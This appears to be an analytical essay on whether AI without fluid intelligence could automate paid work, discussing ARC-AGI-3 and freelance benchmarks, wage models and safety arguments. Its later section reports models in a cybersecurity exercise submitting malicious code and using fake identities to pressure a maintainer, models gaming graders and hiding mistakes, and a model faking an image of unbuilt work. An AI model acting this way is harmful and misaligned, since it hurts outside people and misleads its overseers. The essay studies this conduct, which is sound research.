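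### From all of today's work to tomorrow's

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects, such as designing buildings and making video games. The best agents failed nearly all of them in October 2025, but the paper also discusses what success would imply. Electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, and those people retrained for jobs that calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues think AI is different because it has general cognitive skills. In their view, an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" could probably automate new jobs as they arose.

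Overfitting means learning the training examples so closely that performance suffers on anything else. A system that learned every current task separately, as Bricken suggested, might do all existing work but fail at new kinds. Calling it overfitted would then be true by definition. Developers could test for overfitting by leaving whole fields, such as subtitling and interior design, out of training and measuring how well the system did in them. The index keeps 230 of its projects private so that models can't memorize them, but an unseen logo project is still a new case of logo design. The index also excludes projects that involve working in a team or talking to the client, and a lot of new work may begin with a client who isn't sure what they want.

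A better reason to expect the claim to hold is that adapting to change is already part of many jobs. An accountant, for example, has to learn next year's tax rules as well as apply this year's. A machine that could do the whole job for several years without help from its developer would have to learn the new rules too. But the first threshold for transformative automation requires only a machine that can do every task on a list drawn up in 2026, and such a machine wouldn't have to learn new rules.

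### Paid work after machines catch up

Even if machines learn new tasks faster than people do, people could still have paid work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) The model distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which can stay fixed without holding back growth.

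In the model, the supply of human labor is fixed, while machines can do more every year. Any essential work that only people did would eventually hold back everything else, so it would become worthwhile to use computers there as well. People might still work alongside them, and some supplementary work might stay entirely human.

Wages wouldn't fall to zero, because computing power has other valuable uses. If replacing an hour of someone's work takes $30 worth of computing power, an employer might pay up to $30 for that hour. Restrepo finds that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed, but they would stop rising with output. If total wages rose from $10 trillion to $12 trillion while the economy grew from $20 trillion to $1,000 trillion, workers' share of income would fall from 50 percent to 1.2 percent.

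This describes the long run, but the change could be abrupt for people in a particular job. Autor and colleagues recount that when AT&T installed mechanical telephone switching in American cities between 1920 and 1940, the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. The model also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. That may be true of therapy, one of the paper's examples, but it seems less likely for the work of a priest or a professional athlete.

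The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out the possibility that machines can do each new task only after people have done it. If some of those new tasks were essential, there would always be a few bottlenecks that only people could handle, though these would keep changing. People's wages might then keep rising with the economy, as in the example by Aghion and colleagues in which workers earn about two-thirds of income while doing an ever smaller share of tasks. A short delay that leaves people with only 1 percent of tasks could therefore greatly affect their earnings, provided they can learn each task before machines do.

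## Whether AI scores on novel problems track useful work

If paid work depends heavily on fluid intelligence, AI models that get better at unfamiliar problems should also get better at paid work. Over about three months in the summer of 2026, leading models went from solving almost none of one test of unfamiliar problems to solving most or all of it. Their scores on tests based on paid work had started rising earlier, and the few results since then show much smaller gains.

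### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, with rules that take several steps to work out. People need about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key turns a container, another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner.

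*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers kept the games different from one another. They checked for pairs of games that one program could solve with at least 50 percent less code than two separate solutions, because such games were probably too similar. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of the ten finished.

Models score well only if they solve a game in few moves:

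level score = (moves a person needs ÷ moves the model needs)²

A model that uses twice as many moves as a person scores 25 percent, and one that uses five times as many scores 4 percent. To save money, ARC Prize ends an attempt once it exceeds five times a person's moves. Later levels count for more than early ones. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using three times a person's moves, would score 0.7 percent overall.

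This scoring can make steady progress look sudden. If successive models needed ten times as many moves as a person, then five times, then twice, then the same number, they would score 0, 4, 25 and 100 percent. A model can therefore score near zero and still have some ability to handle new games.

A typical person wouldn't score 100 percent either, because scores are measured against people who finished the level. OpenAI estimates in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

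### From 1.5 percent to 62.7 percent in three months

OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6 percent by December, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed near zero for longer. The best model at the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by those two models, which also scored below 1 percent. According to The Decoder, the models often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted their moves following the wrong rules. They also drew the wrong conclusions from success. In one game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level because its mistaken theory happened to work there, and it never recovered when the theory failed on the next level.

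Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at the start of June, according to Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent later that month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories.

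The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for basing its announcement on the higher figure. Only scores from the standard setup can be fairly compared with the 7.8 percent, but a rise to 62.7 percent in eight weeks is still very large. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent in the standard setup.

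ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup, on 96 percent of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were and which moves to make, in order. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games might need many more moves than people.

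But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. At these prices, a firm would save money by giving a novel problem of this size to a person.

### Tests made from paid work

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance commissions. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority judge the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

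In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that the projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or only 1.2 percent of the total value. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. (Import AI (2026) reported 16.1 percent for Fable 5 when the results first came out in July.)

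The graders have to be people because AI judges are too lenient. An automated judge that matched human graders on older models accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice the fake.

OpenAI's GDPval covers more ordinary office work. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call a tie. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60 percent of these comparisons and tied 14 percent, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 percent.

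Novelty doesn't explain the gap between GDPval and Remote Labor Index scores well, since neither test selects for unfamiliar problems. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, identifies the kind of output as the clearest difference. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, while the Remote Labor Index mostly requires outputs such as videos and 3D models, which AI handles less well. Formatting may also have raised the models' GDPval scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* notes that early models did better on formatted documents than on plain text and suggests that graders were responding to layout.

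Brand and Burnham argue that even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't mean that AI could do whole jobs. Each task comes as a single written request, and the worker never has to ask the client what they meant or keep a company's wider plans in mind. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply all the necessary information and nothing else. APEX-Agents hides the relevant files among unrelated ones, and the best score there was 30 percent, although its tasks take people only about two hours. But the tasks were also designed to be hard for models, so the unrelated files may not be the main reason for the low score. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly on such tests to change jobs much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

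A much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), used short samples of ordinary work. People with experience of the work gave over 60,000 ratings of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The study found that models improve gradually at almost everything (a rising tide), rather than suddenly going from failing at a narrow set of tasks to doing them well (a crashing wave). On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030.

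Success here means that a manager would accept the work as "minimally sufficient" without edits, a lower bar than matching a professional. Task length mattered little. In preliminary results, Mertens and colleagues estimate that making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate from 60 to about 52 percent. Similarly, projects in the Remote Labor Index that took freelancers longer were no harder for AI.

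### The dates side by side

The table gives leading scores on both kinds of test, using the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Tests made from paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | – | – |
| October 2025 | – | – | Remote Labor Index 2.5% (Manus) |
| December 2025 | 37.6% (Opus 4.5) | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | – | Remote Labor Index 4.2% (Opus 4.6); GDPval 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
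| March 2026 | – | 0.5% (Opus 4.6) | – |
| June 2026 | 89.2% (Fable 5) | 1.5% (Opus 4.8) | – |
| July 2026 | 92.5% (GPT-5.6) | 30.2% (Opus 5) | Remote Labor Index 15.8% (Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 79% (Fable 5.2) | – |

Some of the gains on paid work clearly came before models could do well on ARC-AGI-3. Models passed parity with professionals on GDPval before ARC-AGI-3 existed, and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, then scored 0.2 percent on it. Three models took both ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index:

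| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The automation rate doubled while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose by one percentage point. Part of the increase in the automation rate came from a better setup, since the later agents had more software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticize their drafts. Fable 5 nearly doubled Opus 4.8's rate with the same tools, but had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50. ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so the largest gain on freelance work can't be compared with a change in that score.

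Three models are too few for a useful correlation, and all three scored too low on ARC-AGI-3 to show how a high-scoring model would do on paid work. The freelance scores are also imprecise. Fable 5's 15.8 percent is about 38 of 240 projects, a small enough sample that its rate on similar projects could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 21 percent.

Evidence from after the jump is thin. The Remote Labor Index update came out before Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and EconoTimes (2026), in an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, notes that OpenAI didn't publish a GDPval score for the model. The best available comparison is from programming. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines several coding tests into an index, where the models that also have standard ARC-AGI-3 scores did as follows:

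| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Coding Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 62 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but an eightfold rise in the novelty score came with a gain of only seven points in coding. Astra did much better than Sol on one of the component tests (56 against 37 percent) and slightly worse on another (68 against 72). Artificial Analysis also found that Astra took 24 turns on each GDPval task, compared with 45 for Sol. This may reflect the same tendency to use fewer moves that Astra showed in the games, though fewer turns don't necessarily mean better work.

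GPT-6 Astra also fell short of a good employee in Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's tasks, described earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to tell what the user wanted, and that most feedback was negative. This evidence is a blogger's impression and a selection of users' comments, but it suggests that a model that can discover a game's hidden goal may still fail to work out what a client wants.

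### Three ways to read the scores

The early gains on paid work may not have needed the skill that ARC-AGI-3 measures. Mertens and colleagues' results support this, because models were already doing most of the sampled text tasks acceptably in 2024, a year before o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. If unfamiliar problems had been keeping models from doing a large share of such work, we would also expect a "crashing wave", a sudden jump in success rates, once models learned to solve them. The study can't show whether that has now happened, since its published success rates stop in the third quarter of 2025.

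This reading is limited because some kind of skill at unfamiliar puzzles was improving while freelance scores rose. ARC-AGI-2 scores more than doubled between December 2025 and June 2026, although ARC-AGI-3 scores stayed near zero. Fable 5 also failed 84 percent of the freelance projects, and those may need more fluid intelligence than the ones it completed.

Both kinds of score may also rise because models are getting better at almost everything. Newer models have more training, longer contexts and better tools, which help with both games and spreadsheets. Any two scores that rise over time will look related, just as children's height and vocabulary do. To separate skill at new problems from general improvement, researchers would need to compare models released at about the same time. In September 2026, new models' ARC-AGI-3 scores ranged from 3 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to almost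 100 percent for GPT-6, according to ARC Prize's results table, though the table mixes test setups, which could account for some of the difference. If skill at new problems matters separately, models with high ARC-AGI-3 scores should do better on freelance projects than equally knowledgeable models with low scores.

Training may have covered the novelty tests themselves. The files for ARC's grid puzzles represent colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC uses for those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material.

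A model can't memorize the answers to private puzzles by seeing the public ones. But developers can have it invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, a private puzzle may be only a new case of a familiar kind. ARC Prize, the organization of Chollet and colleagues, calls this "overfitting on knowledge" and believes it happened with the first two versions of the test, but couldn't tell whether developers had done it on purpose or how much it had helped.

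GPT-5.6's scores fit this explanation. In the same month, it scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3's games, so what it had learned from the puzzles transferred poorly to the games. But the standard setup accounted for part of the low ARC-AGI-3 score, as described earlier. In a better setup, the model scored 38.3 percent on the public games, not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

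ARC Prize tried to make ARC-AGI-3 harder to overfit. Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different. Software designed around some games may not help on others. Before the launch, researchers studied three of the public games and then wrote special software around Opus 4.6. The software raised the model's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one of the other public games, but the score stayed at 0 in another.

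A developer could generate thousands of imitation games for training, so a high score doesn't prove fluid intelligence. But training on similar tasks seems to explain less of Astra's score than of the ARC-AGI-2 scores, because Astra used fewer moves than the median person on games designed to differ from the public ones. The next version of the test will provide better evidence. If models score near zero again when the format changes, training on similar tasks probably explained much of their success on the old version.

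Overfitting would weaken the claim that models have acquired fluid intelligence, but it would strengthen the case that automation can happen without fluid intelligence. Bricken and Douglas proposed training models on each kind of office task until little about it was new to them. If developers did the same with a test designed to resist preparation, ordinary office tasks may not be much harder to cover.

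### Broken files and unchecked work

The reasons freelance projects fail are more informative than the overall scores. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' comments from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents by defect, and a project could have more than one.

| Defect | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

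Since nearly every project failed but fewer than half were of poor quality, about half must have failed only because the files were broken, incomplete or inconsistent. Examples include a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed between pictures. These failures don't look like difficulty with a new kind of problem. Some may have been caused by the original setup, which Brand and Burnham report gave agents one hour per project and little of the relevant software.

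Poor-quality work is harder to interpret. In one of the newer projects, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a stone of a different shape. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a jeweller, this project is a new case of a familiar task. The model probably had too little training with 3D software, or couldn't detect the flaws in its own design.

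Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking requires looking at a building from several angles or playing through a game. The agents did best on projects they could complete with text, code or a single generated image. The Center for AI Safety found that an independent AI critic improved results because the agents were too optimistic about their own work, but didn't report the size of the improvement.

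Similar defects appeared in routine office work. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack, a tedious but familiar task. One agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

Checking one's work is partly like solving a novel problem. An agent that notices a misshapen ring has to work out what went wrong and try something else, and Opus 4.7 failed at something similar when it never checked why it had passed the first level of a game. Better fluid intelligence might therefore reduce these defects even in familiar work. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra's models of the games impressive but expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real tasks, because nobody knows how robust the ability is (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

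Running Astra on the Remote Labor Index with Fable 5's tools and budget would help show whether skill at unfamiliar games carries over to freelance work. If Astra's automation rate were still around 16 percent, that skill would appear to help little. If the rate were far higher, researchers could give Fable 5 a list of the defects in each project it had failed and let it try again. If it then succeeded, it had lacked only the ability to see its mistakes. If it still failed, it may have lacked practice with the software or the ability to work out a solution, and extra training on similar projects could help show which.

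## Whether automation without fluid intelligence would be safer

Automating most work with AI that has only crystallized skill might be less dangerous than automating it with AI that can also solve unfamiliar problems. AI with only crystallized skill should behave much as it did when developers tested it. Firms would still need people for unfamiliar problems, which would give those people some bargaining power. Automation might also reach one kind of work at a time, leaving governments time to respond. However, the two best-known works behind these arguments don't assume that AI will lack fluid intelligence.

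### Behavior close to what developers tested

Suppose a developer tests a payment system on 3,000 randomly chosen payments and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a clean test would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.999^3,000). The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. In general, after *n* clean tests,

error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*

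Tests of an automated payment system predict its later behavior only if the system stays the same and the payments it handles resemble those in the test. A system with only crystallized skill should stay the same once training stops, and it is unlikely to invent a way of moving money that no tester has thought of.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that developers can separate learning from competence, as happened in Henry Molaison's case. A developer can train a system, freeze it and release it, then train and test each upgrade separately. Drexler imagined an economy of such services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. A translation service, for example, could have extensive knowledge of the world without needing to make long-term plans.

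But Drexler assumed far more ability than crystallized skill. His services are "superintelligent-level" and include developing new services, so together they can handle new kinds of problems even if each product stays fixed. He argued that people could organize very capable AI safely, not that AI would be safe because it lacked an ability.

Freezing a system also guarantees less than it might seem to. GPT-6 Astra doesn't retrain itself between moves, yet it works out the rules of unfamiliar games as it plays. Tests of a frozen model that can reason this way may miss what it would do in a new situation, so a lack of fluid intelligence would make Drexler's approach more reliable. (Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fit well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had expected.)

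When a system without fluid intelligence encounters something new, it may confidently apply the wrong familiar response instead of stopping, as KataGo did when it rated its chances of winning above 99 percent in games it was about to lose. Tests can also give a misleading picture of how a system handles ordinary cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a sepsis prediction tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

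### People whom firms still need

If people alone can solve unfamiliar problems, firms and governments have to keep some of them willing to work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They compare this to factories, where people who once worked by hand now monitor machines. They think market forces will drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

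This protects people only if they are hard to replace. In 1981 President Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and the government kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who hadn't joined the strike. Bargaining power may also end up with very few people. In the earlier example of a firm that passes exceptions up, one expert could support 50 workers or 500 machines. If a firm with 500 clerks and ten experts replaced the clerks with machines, it would need only one expert, who would have a lot of leverage, while the other 509 people would have none.

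### Change one sector at a time

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect slow change because inventing a method, building products with it and getting organizations to use them are separate steps, each with its own speed limit. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Factories took almost 40 years to get much benefit from electricity because they first had to reorganize around it. Much of what organizations know is also unwritten, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, has to learn through its own trial and error.

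They do make one important assumption, that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predicted, for example, that it wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The near-tie between bots and professional forecasters in 2026 doesn't refute this, but it wouldn't take much more improvement from the bots to do so.

If AI lacked fluid intelligence, there would be more reason to expect slow change, because developers would have to collect data and build graders for each kind of work. But the change might not come one sector at a time. Mertens and colleagues found that models improved gradually at almost all the text tasks they sampled. If automation followed that pattern, governments would have warning but would have to deal with many sectors at once.

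Slow adoption also gives no protection against criminals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't need to reorganize a company before using AI to cause harm. AI can learn the necessary skills from data, since many attacks and frauds use familiar methods. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in defenses for places such as hospitals, schools and power grids, and think governments have done too little.

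### Systems that fail together

Suppose 1,000 banks use AI systems that each have a 1 percent chance of failing badly in a crisis. On average, ten banks will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that 30 or more fail is less than one in a million. But if all the banks use the same model and it fails in the same situations everywhere, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together.

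Weak fluid intelligence makes automation riskier in a crisis, because a crisis is often unlike anything in the training data. In early 2020, demand forecasts based on ordinary years failed to predict how much toilet paper people would buy. Shop managers hadn't expected the rush either, but they could work out within days that they should limit purchases. Systems with fluid intelligence might adapt too, though identical copies could all settle on the same bad idea.

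Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new rules for halting trading. This supports their view that institutions can adapt, but the regulators could learn from the crash only because the market recovered. A failure in the power grid or the food supply might be harder to reverse.

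### Losing the skill to take over

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave people the hardest part, taking over when something goes wrong. But automation removes the daily practice that would prepare people to do this. She warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant may do well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience.

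More recent evidence supports her point about practice. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments, so their thinking had suffered more than their physical skills. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomized trial, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

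How much practice people lose depends on how exceptions reach them. An expert who supports 500 machines sees unusual problems all day, while a pilot may wait years for an emergency and then have seconds to respond. But even that expert had to learn the routine work first. In Ide's model, juniors exchange their labor for training, which firms may not preserve once machines take over that labor. Juniors can't make up the difference by accepting wages below zero, and they can't easily borrow against skills they don't have yet, so firms have little reason to consider how much juniors would gain from training.

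Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the loss of people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. If *z* is that ability, from 0 to 1, and *s* is how much people still explore problems for themselves, then in the paper's numerical example

change in *z* = 4*s* × *z*² × (1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*) × *z*

The first part is what people gain from practice, and the second is what they lose without it. Because of the *z*², people with more ability gain more from each hour of practice. AI that supplies answers lowers *s* from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 with the heaviest use. The table shows where ability settles if it starts high.

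| Intensity of AI use | Exploration (*s*) | Ability in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0 |

Ability declines gradually, then collapses once AI use passes about 0.58. Removing the AI afterwards may not restore it. With these numbers, though, ability recovers without help unless it has fallen below about 0.05, so people would have a long time to reverse the decline. Battu chose the numbers for illustration rather than measuring them. In the same model, AI that helps people explore, for instance by suggesting competing explanations for them to test, increases their ability.

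People would presumably lose practice even faster if machines had fluid intelligence, but firms would then depend less on people to solve unfamiliar problems. A particular danger of automation without fluid intelligence is that it wears away human skills that firms still need.

### Losing influence through replacement alone

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines fill those roles more cheaply, each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, but together the replacements remove much of the reason governments and companies have to respond to what people want. These effects can reinforce one another, for example when companies that earn more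 from AI spend more lobbying for rules that favor further replacement.

Countries that depend on oil are a partial precedent. A government that can pay its police from oil revenue needs less cooperation from taxpayers, and several such governments are highly repressive. Norway shows that repression isn't inevitable, but Norway was already a stable democracy before it found oil.

Most of this replacement could happen through crystallized skill. Collecting taxes, processing benefits and watching camera footage are largely familiar work, and a ruler who can automate them needs fewer willing officials. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is weaker if unfamiliar problems remain a bottleneck and solving them takes large numbers of people, because the economy would still need those people and might pay them well. The argument is only slightly weaker if a few thousand specialists are enough.

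### Misconduct with familiar methods

AI without fluid intelligence might still deceive or attack people without being told to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block attacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

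Fake identities and malicious code are old methods, and a model can learn about them from text. AISI thinks the model was mainly persisting with a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the setup led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in some runs where it had what it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or specifically told it not to.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So more knowledge about harm would not have been enough to prevent the attacks.

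Such incidents may be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training. Anthropic already knew of four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during exercises, and the search found no others as serious. But most of the transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach outside systems, so the search is weak evidence of how often a model with that chance would misuse it.

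These cases don't settle whether misconduct needs fluid intelligence, because the models may have had some. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the other two actions in AISI's exercise, had already shown some skill at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Searching for a way around an obstacle may take reasoning even if every method tried is familiar. When AISI replayed the scenario for its October 2026 account of the incident, newer Claude models attacked less, so misconduct doesn't simply increase with ability. But they said more often that they were being tested, and might behave differently when they don't suspect a test. A better experiment would be to run the same exercise on models with similar knowledge but very different scores on novel problems.

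Training can also reward bad conduct directly. Paul Christiano, who helped develop AI training from human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) traces this concern to training that rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and reports that models are learning to game the grading.

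Christiano wasn't describing AI that lacks fluid intelligence, and a takeover would probably require a lot of it. But a model can learn to game a grader as it learns any other habit, and automating work one task at a time requires many graders. In the earlier example, covering 100,000 kinds of task took ten million practice tasks. If one grader in 1,000 gave a higher score to work that hid a mistake, 10,000 practice tasks would train the model to hide mistakes. An accountant's AI could then hide an error in an ordinary tax return.

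### If the plateau lasts

If AI did most familiar work but stayed poor at unfamiliar problems for 30 years, the arguments for safety would be fairly strong. Developers could gather decades of evidence about systems that changed only in limited ways. If governments needed five years to respond to an accident with an enforced rule, they could do so six times. An AI system that tried to take power would have to rely on known methods, which people could prepare for.

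The main dangers would build up slowly, and some have known remedies. Airlines already make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI. Banks could use systems from different developers, although these might still share some weaknesses, as KataGo's carried over to other Go programs to a small extent. But each firm would pay for these precautions while much of the benefit went to others. Battu's model likewise predicts that firms will use more answer-giving AI than is good for society. Thirty years is also long enough for the last people who learned a job without AI to retire, and for governments to get used to needing fewer citizens.

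A world automated by AI without fluid intelligence would probably be safer than one with equally widespread AI that had it, mainly because people could better anticipate what the systems might do. It would still have plenty of fraud, cyberattacks and automated surveillance.

### If fluid intelligence arrives soon afterwards

Suppose the plateau lasts only three years, perhaps because AI speeds up the research that ends it. Governments might still be responding to the first accidents when it ends. The Polish doctors' results fell within months, so doctors and pilots could already be out of practice, but most would still remember how to work without AI.

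The greatest danger would be giving a system with fluid intelligence the access granted to earlier systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would soon be shut down. This safeguard works well for a system that stays much the same. But a company might trust an AI system with payments after it had handled five million without a serious error, then install a new version that has fluid intelligence. The new version might handle every familiar payment better and still find ways to move money that nobody had tested. The five million payments would be evidence only about the old version, but the new one would keep its passwords and spending limits.

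*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this shows AI will remain like earlier technologies. The objection seems right if the plateau is short, because years of safe use would mostly be evidence about the ability AI already had.

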